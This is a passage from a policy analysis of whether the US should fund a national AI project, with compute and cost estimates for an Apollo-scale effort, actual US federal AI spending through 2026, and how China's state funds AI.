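Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way "by late 26/27/28", so his forecast could still prove correct within the next two years. No American project of the kind he described was publicly known in December 2026. The closest is the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October. Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate federal work and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. The director of national intelligence leads it, which fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that security officials would take charge, but the relationship with the companies does not fit that expectation, because their executives had just signed a voluntary accord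 under which they would in effect police themselves.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission no longer gives an AGI programme the same prominence. The ten priority recommendations in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) include a national goal for quantum computing by 2030 but no AGI programme, although one recommendation on technology competition with China is classified. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the next year's 30 recommendations, and the AI items in that summary concern the security of Chinese models and the export of chips. Congress has meanwhile taken an interest in another use of public money, government shareholdings in AI firms. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discussed these in August 2026 as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates.

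The Commission and Aschenbrenner also assumed that China was a rival seeking AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If Chan is right, a crash programme would be much less urgent, though Chinese policymakers could change their minds, perhaps in response to an American programme.

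So far, then, companies have paid for the buildout that Aschenbrenner thought Congress would have to fund.

### What an Apollo-sized budget could buy

The most detailed estimate of what a state project could build is the one that Berg and Ho published in July 2025. They imagine a project that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's compute, and that spends the same share of GDP as Manhattan or Apollo did at its peak. They take the Apollo figure of 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year, keep it up for three years, and work out the largest training run it could support:

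1. Hardware takes 80 per cent of the budget, or $195 billion a year.
2. At the prices of the time, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought 22 billion operations per second. The first year's money therefore buys 4.3 × 10²¹ operations per second.
3. Chips get 30 per cent better per dollar each year, so the second year's money buys 1.3 times as much and the third year's 1.69 times. The total is 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
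4. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed, but a real training run achieves only about 40 per cent of a chip's maximum. Together these reduce the total to 1.4 × 10²².
5. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

A Manhattan-sized budget, 0.4 per cent of GDP or $122 billion a year, would buy half as much. Berg and Ho reach a similar figure by assuming instead that the project takes over the AI hardware American companies were likely to buy from Nvidia anyway. That hardware is equivalent to 27 million H100s and, by their reckoning, could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. (With the running time and efficiency in the list above, 27 million H100s would perform only about 1.8 × 10²⁹.) Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times that used for the largest model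 known when they wrote.

Berg and Ho estimate that those 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They think a determined government could obtain it. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the plants for the project would cost only about $8 billion. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give its own orders priority, or it could take power from existing stations near a large site.

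The calculation, which is not a forecast or a recommendation, assumes money and political support and leaves out the rise in chip prices that such a large buyer would cause. Berg and Ho also warn that a national project might start during a war, for example over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to be able to supply all the hardware.

Nobody started such a project in 2025, so the date has also slipped. If the government began in January 2027 with the same budget and bought only its own chips, two more years of improvement would raise the result to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, but not until the end of 2029. The largest private runs would also reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2029 if they kept growing fourfold a year, a possibility Epoch AI had examined in earlier work. An Apollo-sized programme that did not use the companies' chips might therefore be no faster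 than the companies.

### What public money would add

At the Apollo rate of $244 billion a year, the government would spend $732 billion over three years, about what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. Its annual spending would add about a third to the buildout already under way.

Pooling existing chips would speed up a government project more than buying new ones. The largest training run uses only a fraction of the country's AI chips, because the chips are divided among competing companies that also need them to serve customers. Berg and Ho estimate that putting everything under one organisation would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. At fourfold growth a year, that equals about one year of progress. The gain comes only once, since the pooled project would afterwards grow no faster than the total stock of chips.

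Pooling would also cost much less than an Apollo-sized programme, because a government could rent the chips for only the length of the run. Epoch AI puts the cost of one gigawatt of data centre at $8.5 billion a year, so 18 gigawatts for 100 days would cost about $42 billion. The companies would also want compensation for the customers they turned away, who would include much of American business. Even so, the bill would be closer to 0.1 per cent of GDP than to Apollo's 0.8 per cent, so getting legal authority and the companies' consent would be a bigger obstacle than paying interest on the debt.

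The government could also speed up construction with priority orders and faster permits. Berg and Ho consider the data centre sites at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. Bringing Abilene up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity, and bringing Homer City up to the same level would take about 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. Other electricity users would pay for much of this through higher prices.

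The case for public money is stronger for security. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which levels four and five protect a model against theft by a hostile state. In 2024 no AI company had reached even level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs. A company that moved to level five alone would have to pay for vetting, guards and windowless offices. It would also work more slowly and lose staff to competitors with weaker security. A government can remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to take the same measures and paying for them. Nobody has published a good estimate of what this would cost. If security added 10% to the cost of a data centre, a figure invented for illustration, it would cost about $4 billion per gigawatt, or $70 billion for 18 gigawatts.

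Some useful work has few or no paying customers. Harris and Harris give the example of research into controlling AI systems. They think companies turn this research into a product measure instead of asking whether the systems are under control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be another example, because the developer earns nothing when someone else runs a copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance, and recommended building one. A government could pay for such a model with a small part of what a frontier laboratory spends in a year.

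Together, these uses would probably cost the government tens of billions of dollars a year. The cost would reach hundreds of billions only if the government insisted on owning the compute or if private investors stopped paying for it.

### The 1 per cent convention

Forecasters have often assumed that nobody would spend more than about 1 per cent of GDP on a single training run. The figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation in brains and evolution. To turn this comparison into dates, Cotra needed a spending limit, and chose 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents.

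Cotra's limit would be about $330 billion in 2026. It covers only the cost of using the chips for one run. Belfield estimates that buying a cluster costs roughly ten times as much as a run, so a run at the limit would need about $3.3 trillion of chips and buildings. The 2 × 10²⁹ run would cost $42 billion, about an eighth of the limit. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost around $500 million altogether.

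No company is known to have come near the 1 per cent limit, so it remains untested. But 1 per cent has proved too low as a guide to an economy's total spending on AI, since four companies plan capital spending of 2.2 per cent of US GDP this year. Manhattan and Apollo were poor precedents for private investment in AI because taxpayers funded them without expecting any revenue. An investor who expects AI to earn trillions has no reason to stop at 1 per cent.

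The 1 per cent convention may still be relevant to governments, but it reflects what they have spent on single projects, not the most they could spend. The whole Manhattan Project cost about 1 per cent of one year's wartime GDP, while the war as a whole took more than a third. The Covid appropriations also suggest that a government can spend far more than 1 per cent when it believes it faces an emergency. For a programme that Congress debates in an ordinary year, 1 per cent would be high, since Apollo got less than that even at its peak.

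### What money cannot speed up

**Chips.** Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. New factories take years to build, so a sudden increase in demand first raises prices. In the extreme case where output could not rise at all, spending an extra $244 billion on the same equipment as the hyperscalers' $730 billion would raise prices by a third and yield no more chips. The government would get chips that other buyers would otherwise have bought. The Review Commission's 2026 proposals reflect this scarcity. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up wafer, memory and packaging capacity that the United States needs.

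Harris and Harris found that data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, some of which could hide equipment for spying or sabotage, and that moving this production to the United States would take years. A government project would therefore have to choose between starting late and being less secure.

Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts of power is probably too low. They assume 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that a training run achieves 40 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, but a chip running at that rate still draws much more than 40 per cent of its full power. If they multiplied full power by 40 per cent, using the 71 per cent average draw from Epoch AI's later data centre model instead gives about 13 gigawatts. Data centre costs also suggest a higher estimate. At $38 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt, $732 billion would build 17 to 19 gigawatts.

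Either figure exceeds the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity that Berg and Ho counted on for 2027. They also report that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. A project could spread the load over several sites or take electricity from existing users, but power would still limit it much more than Berg and Ho concluded.

Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers. Few people have trained a frontier model, and much of their pay is in company shares, which a government cannot easily match. Strict vetting might also exclude Chinese nationals, who according to Harris and Harris make up a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories. Those who passed would have to work without their own phones and laptops and get permission before travelling to a conference. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment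 and slow research. Belfield, like Harris and Harris, prefers partnerships with companies, which would let the companies keep their staff and pay arrangements, but the staff would still face vetting.

**Time for trial runs.** A run 500 times larger than any before it is likely to fail in new ways. Developers normally work up to such a size through smaller runs, and each has to finish before they can learn from it. Berg and Ho mention that GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer and needed much more work than expected. Extra chips let a project run more experiments at once, but they do little to shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the last. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive. Construction can sometimes go much faster than planners expect, and research may then become the slowest part.

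These limits also affect how a government should borrow. If chips, power and trial runs all take several years, money raised in the first year would sit unused or push up prices. Belfield's plan fits the limits best because each round of buying depends on the result of the previous one, and the government could stop after the pilot with most of the money unspent.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state project would provoke the rival it was meant to beat. A country that saw another nearing superintelligence would fear permanent domination and have good reason to stop the project first. It could corrupt the training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. The three call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.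 They also doubt that such a project could stay secret, as the Manhattan Project largely did, because a data centre that uses as much power as a city is easy to find.

Harris and Harris reply that sabotage is just as likely if companies build superintelligence on their own. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, think the most likely result of the present course is that China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals the model and then wrecks the company's equipment. On this view, a state project would add little danger and bring better defences.

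That is a good answer to the claim that only a state project would invite attack, but it is less convincing on how much danger the project would add. Harris and Harris want their project to delay China's progress and to run offensive operations from the first day, which would give China a further reason to strike. Declaring a race for AGI would also remove any doubt about what the data centres are for.

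Belfield's partnership is partly meant to reassure rivals. An American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if several allied governments and companies had to know about it. The partners would also need to share risk assessments and test results with each other, and could give China edited versions. But each additional partner could also leak information. Belfield ranks an allied project as the least feasible of the three main options, behind a private project and a purely national one.

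The risk of sabotage is another argument against pooling. A single site with most of the country's AI chips would be a far better target than a dozen company sites, and losing it could destroy hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment bought with borrowed money. Spreading the run over several sites would reduce that risk, but the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. In an experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. At the same rate, a 100-day run would take 170 to 230 days, and the project would lose two to four months of the year gained by pooling.

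## What the United States government has paid for

The proposals for an American national AI project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress has approved nothing on that scale. Announced totals can suggest otherwise because a federal programme has several figures. The president requests a sum, Congress appropriates some or none of it, an agency commits the money by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays the bills over the following years. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but by early December Congress had not finished the energy and defence spending bills, so most figures for 2027 are requests or drafts.

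### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the program, which applies AI to scientific research through new supercomputers, cleaned-up datasets and a shared computing platform. Officials compare it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, though it is not meant to build frontier models. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the department started with funds that Congress had already provided for 2026.

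The first sums were small. FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* lists $320 million in December 2025 for a science cloud, a consortium building scientific AI models and related projects, followed by a $293 million competition for research teams. In July the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to speed up the construction of nuclear plants. The department made larger awards in a later round in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

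Also in July, the White House announced a much larger sum in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The total combines contributions from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as grants. The Pentagon's share is over $200 million in 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Roughly a quarter of the announced total therefore depended on 2027 funding that Congress had not yet approved. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other in-kind help.

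For 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion to set up AI supercomputers under a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis Mission work across three offices. A stopgap law keeps the department at its 2026 funding level until 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that funding limits its impact. The department has never given a total cost, and in April its chief of staff said it was hard to define how much it needed.

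Gil justifies the mission by rivalry with China and has warned that the United States must not fall behind in AI-enabled science. The administration's other science requests are hard to reconcile with that warning. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, notes that the 2027 budget would cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The request for the Energy Department's own Office of Science was 13 per cent below its 2026 funding. Congress has been more generous to basic science than the president, giving the foundation about $8.8 billion for 2026 after the administration had asked for $3.9 billion.

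### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requested $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). This is the largest sum that any part of the federal government has sought for AI computing. It would pay for data centres and chips owned by the government, along with some owned and run by contractors. The department argues that buying separate clusters of chips as the need arises is inefficient and fiscally unsustainable.

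DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that $29.5 billion would go to an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers in hardened data centres cleared for secret work. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports another $4.2 billion in a procurement line that received nothing in 2025 or 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, so it isn't comparable with one year of private spending. At Epoch AI's prices, $46 billion would build about one gigawatt of data centre capacity.

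The same document requests $2.4 billion for classified "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects to spread AI through the department. It also requests $53.6 billion for drones, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Little of this is spending on frontier AI. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supply in contested areas, and $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, which lets drones operate together.

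All of the $46 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority, without a filibuster. Republicans had used it in July 2025 to add roughly $150 billion to defence. Cushman, in *Pentagon Budget 2026*, counts $15 billion in that law for producing low-cost weapons and related technology, including AI. For 2027 the administration wanted $350 billion more through reconciliation.

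Congress seems unlikely to pass the $350 billion bill. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen". Rogers added that any smaller version would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

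Senate appropriators saved part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*, includes $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system. If both come out of the $69 billion, as the summary suggests, at most $19 billion remains for everything else, which is too little to fund the AI infrastructure in full. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* does not list AI infrastructure among the priorities that the senators moved, but it does list an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. The House bill gives that group $1 billion.

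Members of Congress accept the argument about rivals. Ken Calvert, in *Calvert Remarks at FY27 Defense Bill Full Committee Markup*, called AI a "critical new arena of competition" when he presented the House bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its spending increases. But the committee put the new money mainly into munitions, missile defence and drones, and argued that steady annual funding would do more than "one-time infusions of cash".

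The military has trouble funding even ordinary AI software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that two presidential directives in June ordered the military and other agencies to adopt AI quickly, but an $87.6 billion emergency request later that month included no dedicated money for the software. Commands buy most of it from operating accounts, which the war with Iran had drained. Lackey's company sells such software and would gain from a dedicated budget line, but the request itself supports the claim. Its closest item is $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

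### Contracts, chip factories and land

Federal contracts with the frontier laboratories are smaller still. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four of them awards with a ceiling of $200 million each. It committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, under a prototype agreement outside the usual procurement rules. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies their chatbots for a dollar per agency, in effect subsidising the government, presumably in the hope of later sales.

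Chip factories have received far more. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, an average of about $8 billion a year, and created a 25 per cent tax credit that the 2025 tax law raised to 35 per cent. The factories also make chips for cars, phones and weapons, and the exact share of the subsidy that supports AI is unknown.

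The government is also offering land. The armed forces can lease out land that they aren't using but want to keep, and accept payment in kind. *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases*, from the partisan news site Conservative Free Press, describes 50-year leases under which private companies would pay for, build and run data centres on Army bases. The investment firm Carlyle would take about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway in Utah. In return, the Army would get some of the computing power. The Treasury pays nothing upfront, though it gives up whatever cash rent the land could have earned. Congress has begun to object to the details. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence bill now requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for military sites.

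The government could also make loans. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital has authority, mostly unused, to lend up to $200 billion to defence suppliers and makers of critical technology. Under federal budget rules, Congress appropriates only the expected loss on a loan, and the department has requested $20 billion for that purpose, also as part of the reconciliation package. If the office expected to lose 10 cents on the dollar, $20 billion would support the full $200 billion of lending, but the Treasury would have to borrow the other $180 billion. The loans could support many things besides AI.

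### Faster tax write-offs

The most valuable federal support for the AI buildout is probably a tax rule that applies to every industry. A company can deduct the cost of a server from its taxable profit, normally over six tax years. A temporary rule allowed a larger deduction in the first year, but that benefit was shrinking each year. The 2025 tax law, which President Trump signed on 4 July, permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year. The rule covers a data centre's chips but not most of its building.

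Take $100 billion of servers that a company buys in 2026 and a corporate tax rate of 21 per cent:

1. Under the old rules the company could have deducted $36 billion in the first year, which would have cut its tax by $7.6 billion.
2. Under the new law it deducts the whole $100 billion and cuts its tax by $21 billion, or $13.4 billion more.
3. Over the next five years it has no deductions left for those servers, so it pays $13.4 billion more tax than it would have paid under the old rules.

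The company has in effect received an interest-free loan. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the delay is worth about $1.4 billion to the company and costs the government about the same. At 7 per cent, the figure is $1.9 billion. The subsidy becomes more expensive as federal borrowing costs rise, without another vote in Congress.

Goldman Sachs expects nearly $600 billion to go into American AI this year. If two-thirds of that is spent on computing hardware, and the buyers have enough taxable profit, the rule would reduce their taxes by about $54 billion in the first year. The lasting cost to the government would be about $5.5 billion. These are rough numbers, and the Treasury publishes no figure for AI alone. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the rule would reduce revenue from all industries by about $363 billion over ten years.

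The rule's effect on the number of data centres built is much less clear. A saving of 1.4 per cent on the price of a server is small compared with the profits investors hope for, and the companies were building quickly before the law passed. The extra cash in the first year may matter more now that several of them have to borrow.

### Stargate is a private project

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, beginning with $100 billion. Private investors and lenders finance the project, with no federal appropriation. The government promised only to help with permits and power.

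OpenAI's fundraising shows how much private money was available. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round. Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank among the commitments. The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more, and that funds from the United Arab Emirates were discussing providing as much as $10 billion of it. One of those funds, MGX, was also an original backer of Stargate. The UAE's state funds may therefore put more cash into OpenAI than the US government has.

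### From grants to shares

In August 2025 the government agreed to take nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. It did not ask Congress for new money, because the Commerce Department used the unpaid part of grants Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act and a related programme for secure military chips. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) gives a higher figure of $11.1 billion, which also includes $2.2 billion of grants Intel had already received.

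The purchase has done very well on paper. *Wind of change*, in the newsletter Better Than Random, reports that Intel traded at around $120 by June 2026. At that price, the government's roughly 435 million shares were worth about $52 billion. Trump put the gain at $60 billion in an interview with TIME, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. The government can't spend any of this until it sells shares or Intel pays dividends.

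The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 federal equity deals, more than half of them by the Commerce Department. They cover industries including rare-earth mining and quantum computing. The government presented its shares in Intel and the mining company MP Materials as long-term strategic holdings, whereas it had promised to sell its stakes in the carmakers it rescued in 2009.

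The talks with AI companies, by contrast, are about giving the public a share of the gains from AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. In June Trump confirmed that officials were considering ways to give the public "pieces" of AI companies. The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of itself. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every large American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The fund would probably need an act of Congress, according to the news site SAN.

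When a laboratory donates shares to the government, the government gains an asset but the laboratory receives no money. If OpenAI sold new shares worth $42.6 billion to the Treasury, it would have that much to spend on chips. If it donates the shares instead, its cash stays the same, its existing owners hold a smaller part of the company, and it gives up the money it could have raised by selling the shares to someone else. The donation resembles a tax paid in shares, so money flows, if at all, from the laboratory to the public.

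The company may still expect something in return. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that this would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, similarly objects in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that a government that owns shares may put its investment ahead of the public interest. A regulator has a conflict of interest if it profits when a company avoids regulation. Owning shares could also make officials more willing to rescue the company if it ran short of money.

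Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would make the transfer compulsory and ten times larger. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of certain AI companies to a fund that would eventually pay the public directly. This bill too would collect from the laboratories without funding them.

No company had announced a transfer to the government by early December. In the TIME interview, published around the start of October, Trump said the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), but he rejected nationalising the leading laboratories. In November he also floated a stake in Nvidia, though no talks had taken place (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking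 by then.

### Public and private money side by side

| Type | Amount | Status | Comparison with a year of private capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis research programmes | $0.6 billion | From 2026 appropriations; payments may run over several years | Poor: mostly research, little construction |
| Genesis in 2027 | $0.47 billion | Senate draft | Poor, for the same reason |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Requested; not appropriated | Same kind of spending, but over several years |
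| Awards to four frontier laboratories | Up to $0.8 billion | Ceilings from 2025; actual spending unclear | None: purchases of services |
| Chip factory incentives | About $8 billion a year | Appropriated for 2022–26 | Poor: factories, and not only for AI |
| Intel shares | $8.9 billion, once | Earlier grants converted into shares | None: overlaps with the row above |
| Faster write-offs on AI hardware | About $54 billion less tax in the first year; about $5.5 billion lasting cost | In law; rough estimate | None: already part of how companies finance their capex |
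| Land on military bases | No cash | Leases under negotiation | None |
| Donated shares in AI companies | $0 to the companies | Talks only | None: money would flow the other way |
| **Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft** | **$720–740 billion** | **Plans for 2026** | **Includes spending abroad and outside AI** |

The public rows can't be added into a meaningful total because they mix requests, ceilings, tax deferrals and money that Congress approved in 2022. The two Genesis rows together equal about 0.15 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend this year. The whole Pentagon request, if Congress granted it in a single year, would equal about 6 per cent.

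### Is Washington building a state programme?

One reading of this record is that the United States is moving towards a state-funded effort. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, which had no budget line a year earlier. It wants to own the hardware, and its plans include a "strategic training core", so it may intend to train models as well as run them. The government has also become Intel's largest shareholder and has authority to lend on a large scale. Most of this would have been unnecessary if the administration had wanted only to remove obstacles for private companies.

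The other reading is that Washington relies on tax rules, land, permits and procurement because private capital is plentiful and appropriations are hard to win. This fits the enacted measures much better. Congress passed the write-offs, which companies can use without further votes. The Intel deal used money Congress had already appropriated, and the base leases use none. When the administration asked for large new sums for Genesis and the Pentagon's data centres, Congress cut the Genesis request and has so far left the data centres unfunded.

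Private capital explains why nobody in Congress is proposing to pay for OpenAI's next training run, but not what happened to the Pentagon request, because no investor will build a classified military network without a government contract. Congress was the obstacle to that request, as appropriators objected to the procedure and put munitions and missile defence first. Their published objections concern unpredictable one-off funding more than interest rates, although the federal deficit makes every new programme harder to fit into the budget.

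The first reading therefore fairly describes what parts of the executive branch want, and the second fairly describes what the United States has paid for. The final 2027 defence bill could change that. Even a tenth of the Pentagon's request would be more than the Energy Department has announced for Genesis so far, and would give the government a data centre programme that later budgets could expand.

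## How China's state funds AI

American officials justify most of their requests for AI money by pointing to China. The Chinese state funds AI mostly by buying shares in companies, steering bank lending and having state-owned companies build data centres. Little of the money goes straight from the budget to a laboratory. A single fund may combine money from the finance ministry, state banks, cities and private investors. A dollar bought about 7.3 yuan in early 2025 and 6.7 in October 2026.

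### The central funds

The largest amount of central fund money already promised is for chips. In May 2024 the finance ministry and 18 other shareholders set up the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), which they promised to pay in over time. Six state-owned banks promised 114 billion yuan of it, about a third, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). The banks' share doesn't come from taxes, but the state would bear much of any loss because it controls the banks.

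The Big Fund has a mixed record. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), notes that the fund's first phase reported a 125 per cent return between 2014 and 2019. In 2022, however, investigators accused senior managers of steering billions to favoured companies and embezzling state money.

The national AI industry fund is more closely linked to frontier models. The industry and finance ministries set it up in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), according to an official news conference reported in Ma and Tan's (2025) *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*. All of that money came from the Big Fund, according to zhangxinyue (2025), so the AI fund added nothing to the public money already promised. Spread over the fund's 13-year life, it comes to about 4.6 billion yuan a year. Alibaba's capital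 expenditure from April to June 2026 alone was 67.7 billion yuan, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

A national venture capital guidance fund has the largest announced target. The finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched it in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) puts the target at 1 trillion yuan, but the central government contributed only 100 billion. It raised this by selling ultra-long special sovereign bonds, The Edge Singapore reports. The other 900 billion would have to come from local governments, state companies, banks and private investors.

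Only a tenth of the target is therefore new central money, and AI will get only part of it because the fund also invests in industries such as biotechnology. Three regional funds worth more than 50 billion yuan each are part of the same scheme, so adding them to the total would count some money twice. The planners control the fund closely. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) reports that the president of the company that runs the fund is also the director of an NDRC centre.

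### Cities and provinces

Local governments run most of the state's venture funds. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of research by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, estimates that central and local government funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries over a decade. The researchers traced the money from 1,863 government funds through intermediate funds to the companies that received it. The money came from taxes, land sales, state companies and banks, so not all of it was budget money.

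About 23 per cent, or some $210 billion, went to AI-related firms. According to the summary, there were 1.4 million such firms, so the average was roughly $150,000 each. Very few of them can be building frontier models.

Local officials choose many of these investments and usually have to make them in their own area. This spreads money to poorer provinces, but it also leads cities to back weak local companies and duplicate each other's projects. DiPippo and colleagues report that more than half of local funds required start-ups to buy back the fund's shares if they missed revenue or listing targets. A start-up that misses its targets then has to repay the money, much as it would a loan.

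By 2025 governments had committed more than 13 trillion yuan to guidance funds but had invested only about half of it, or roughly $900 billion, which is close to the Stanford figure.

Private investors have meanwhile pulled back. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that government-led funds and state companies supplied 81 per cent of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2025, up from 65 per cent in 2019. Much of the outside capital that a new state fund promises to attract is therefore likely to come from other parts of the state.

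Cities also subsidise computing directly. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes compute vouchers in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which help companies rent computing time, along with subsidies for developing models. Vouchers are useful to small companies but would cover little of the cost of a frontier training run. There is no reliable national total for them.

### Loans, data centres and power

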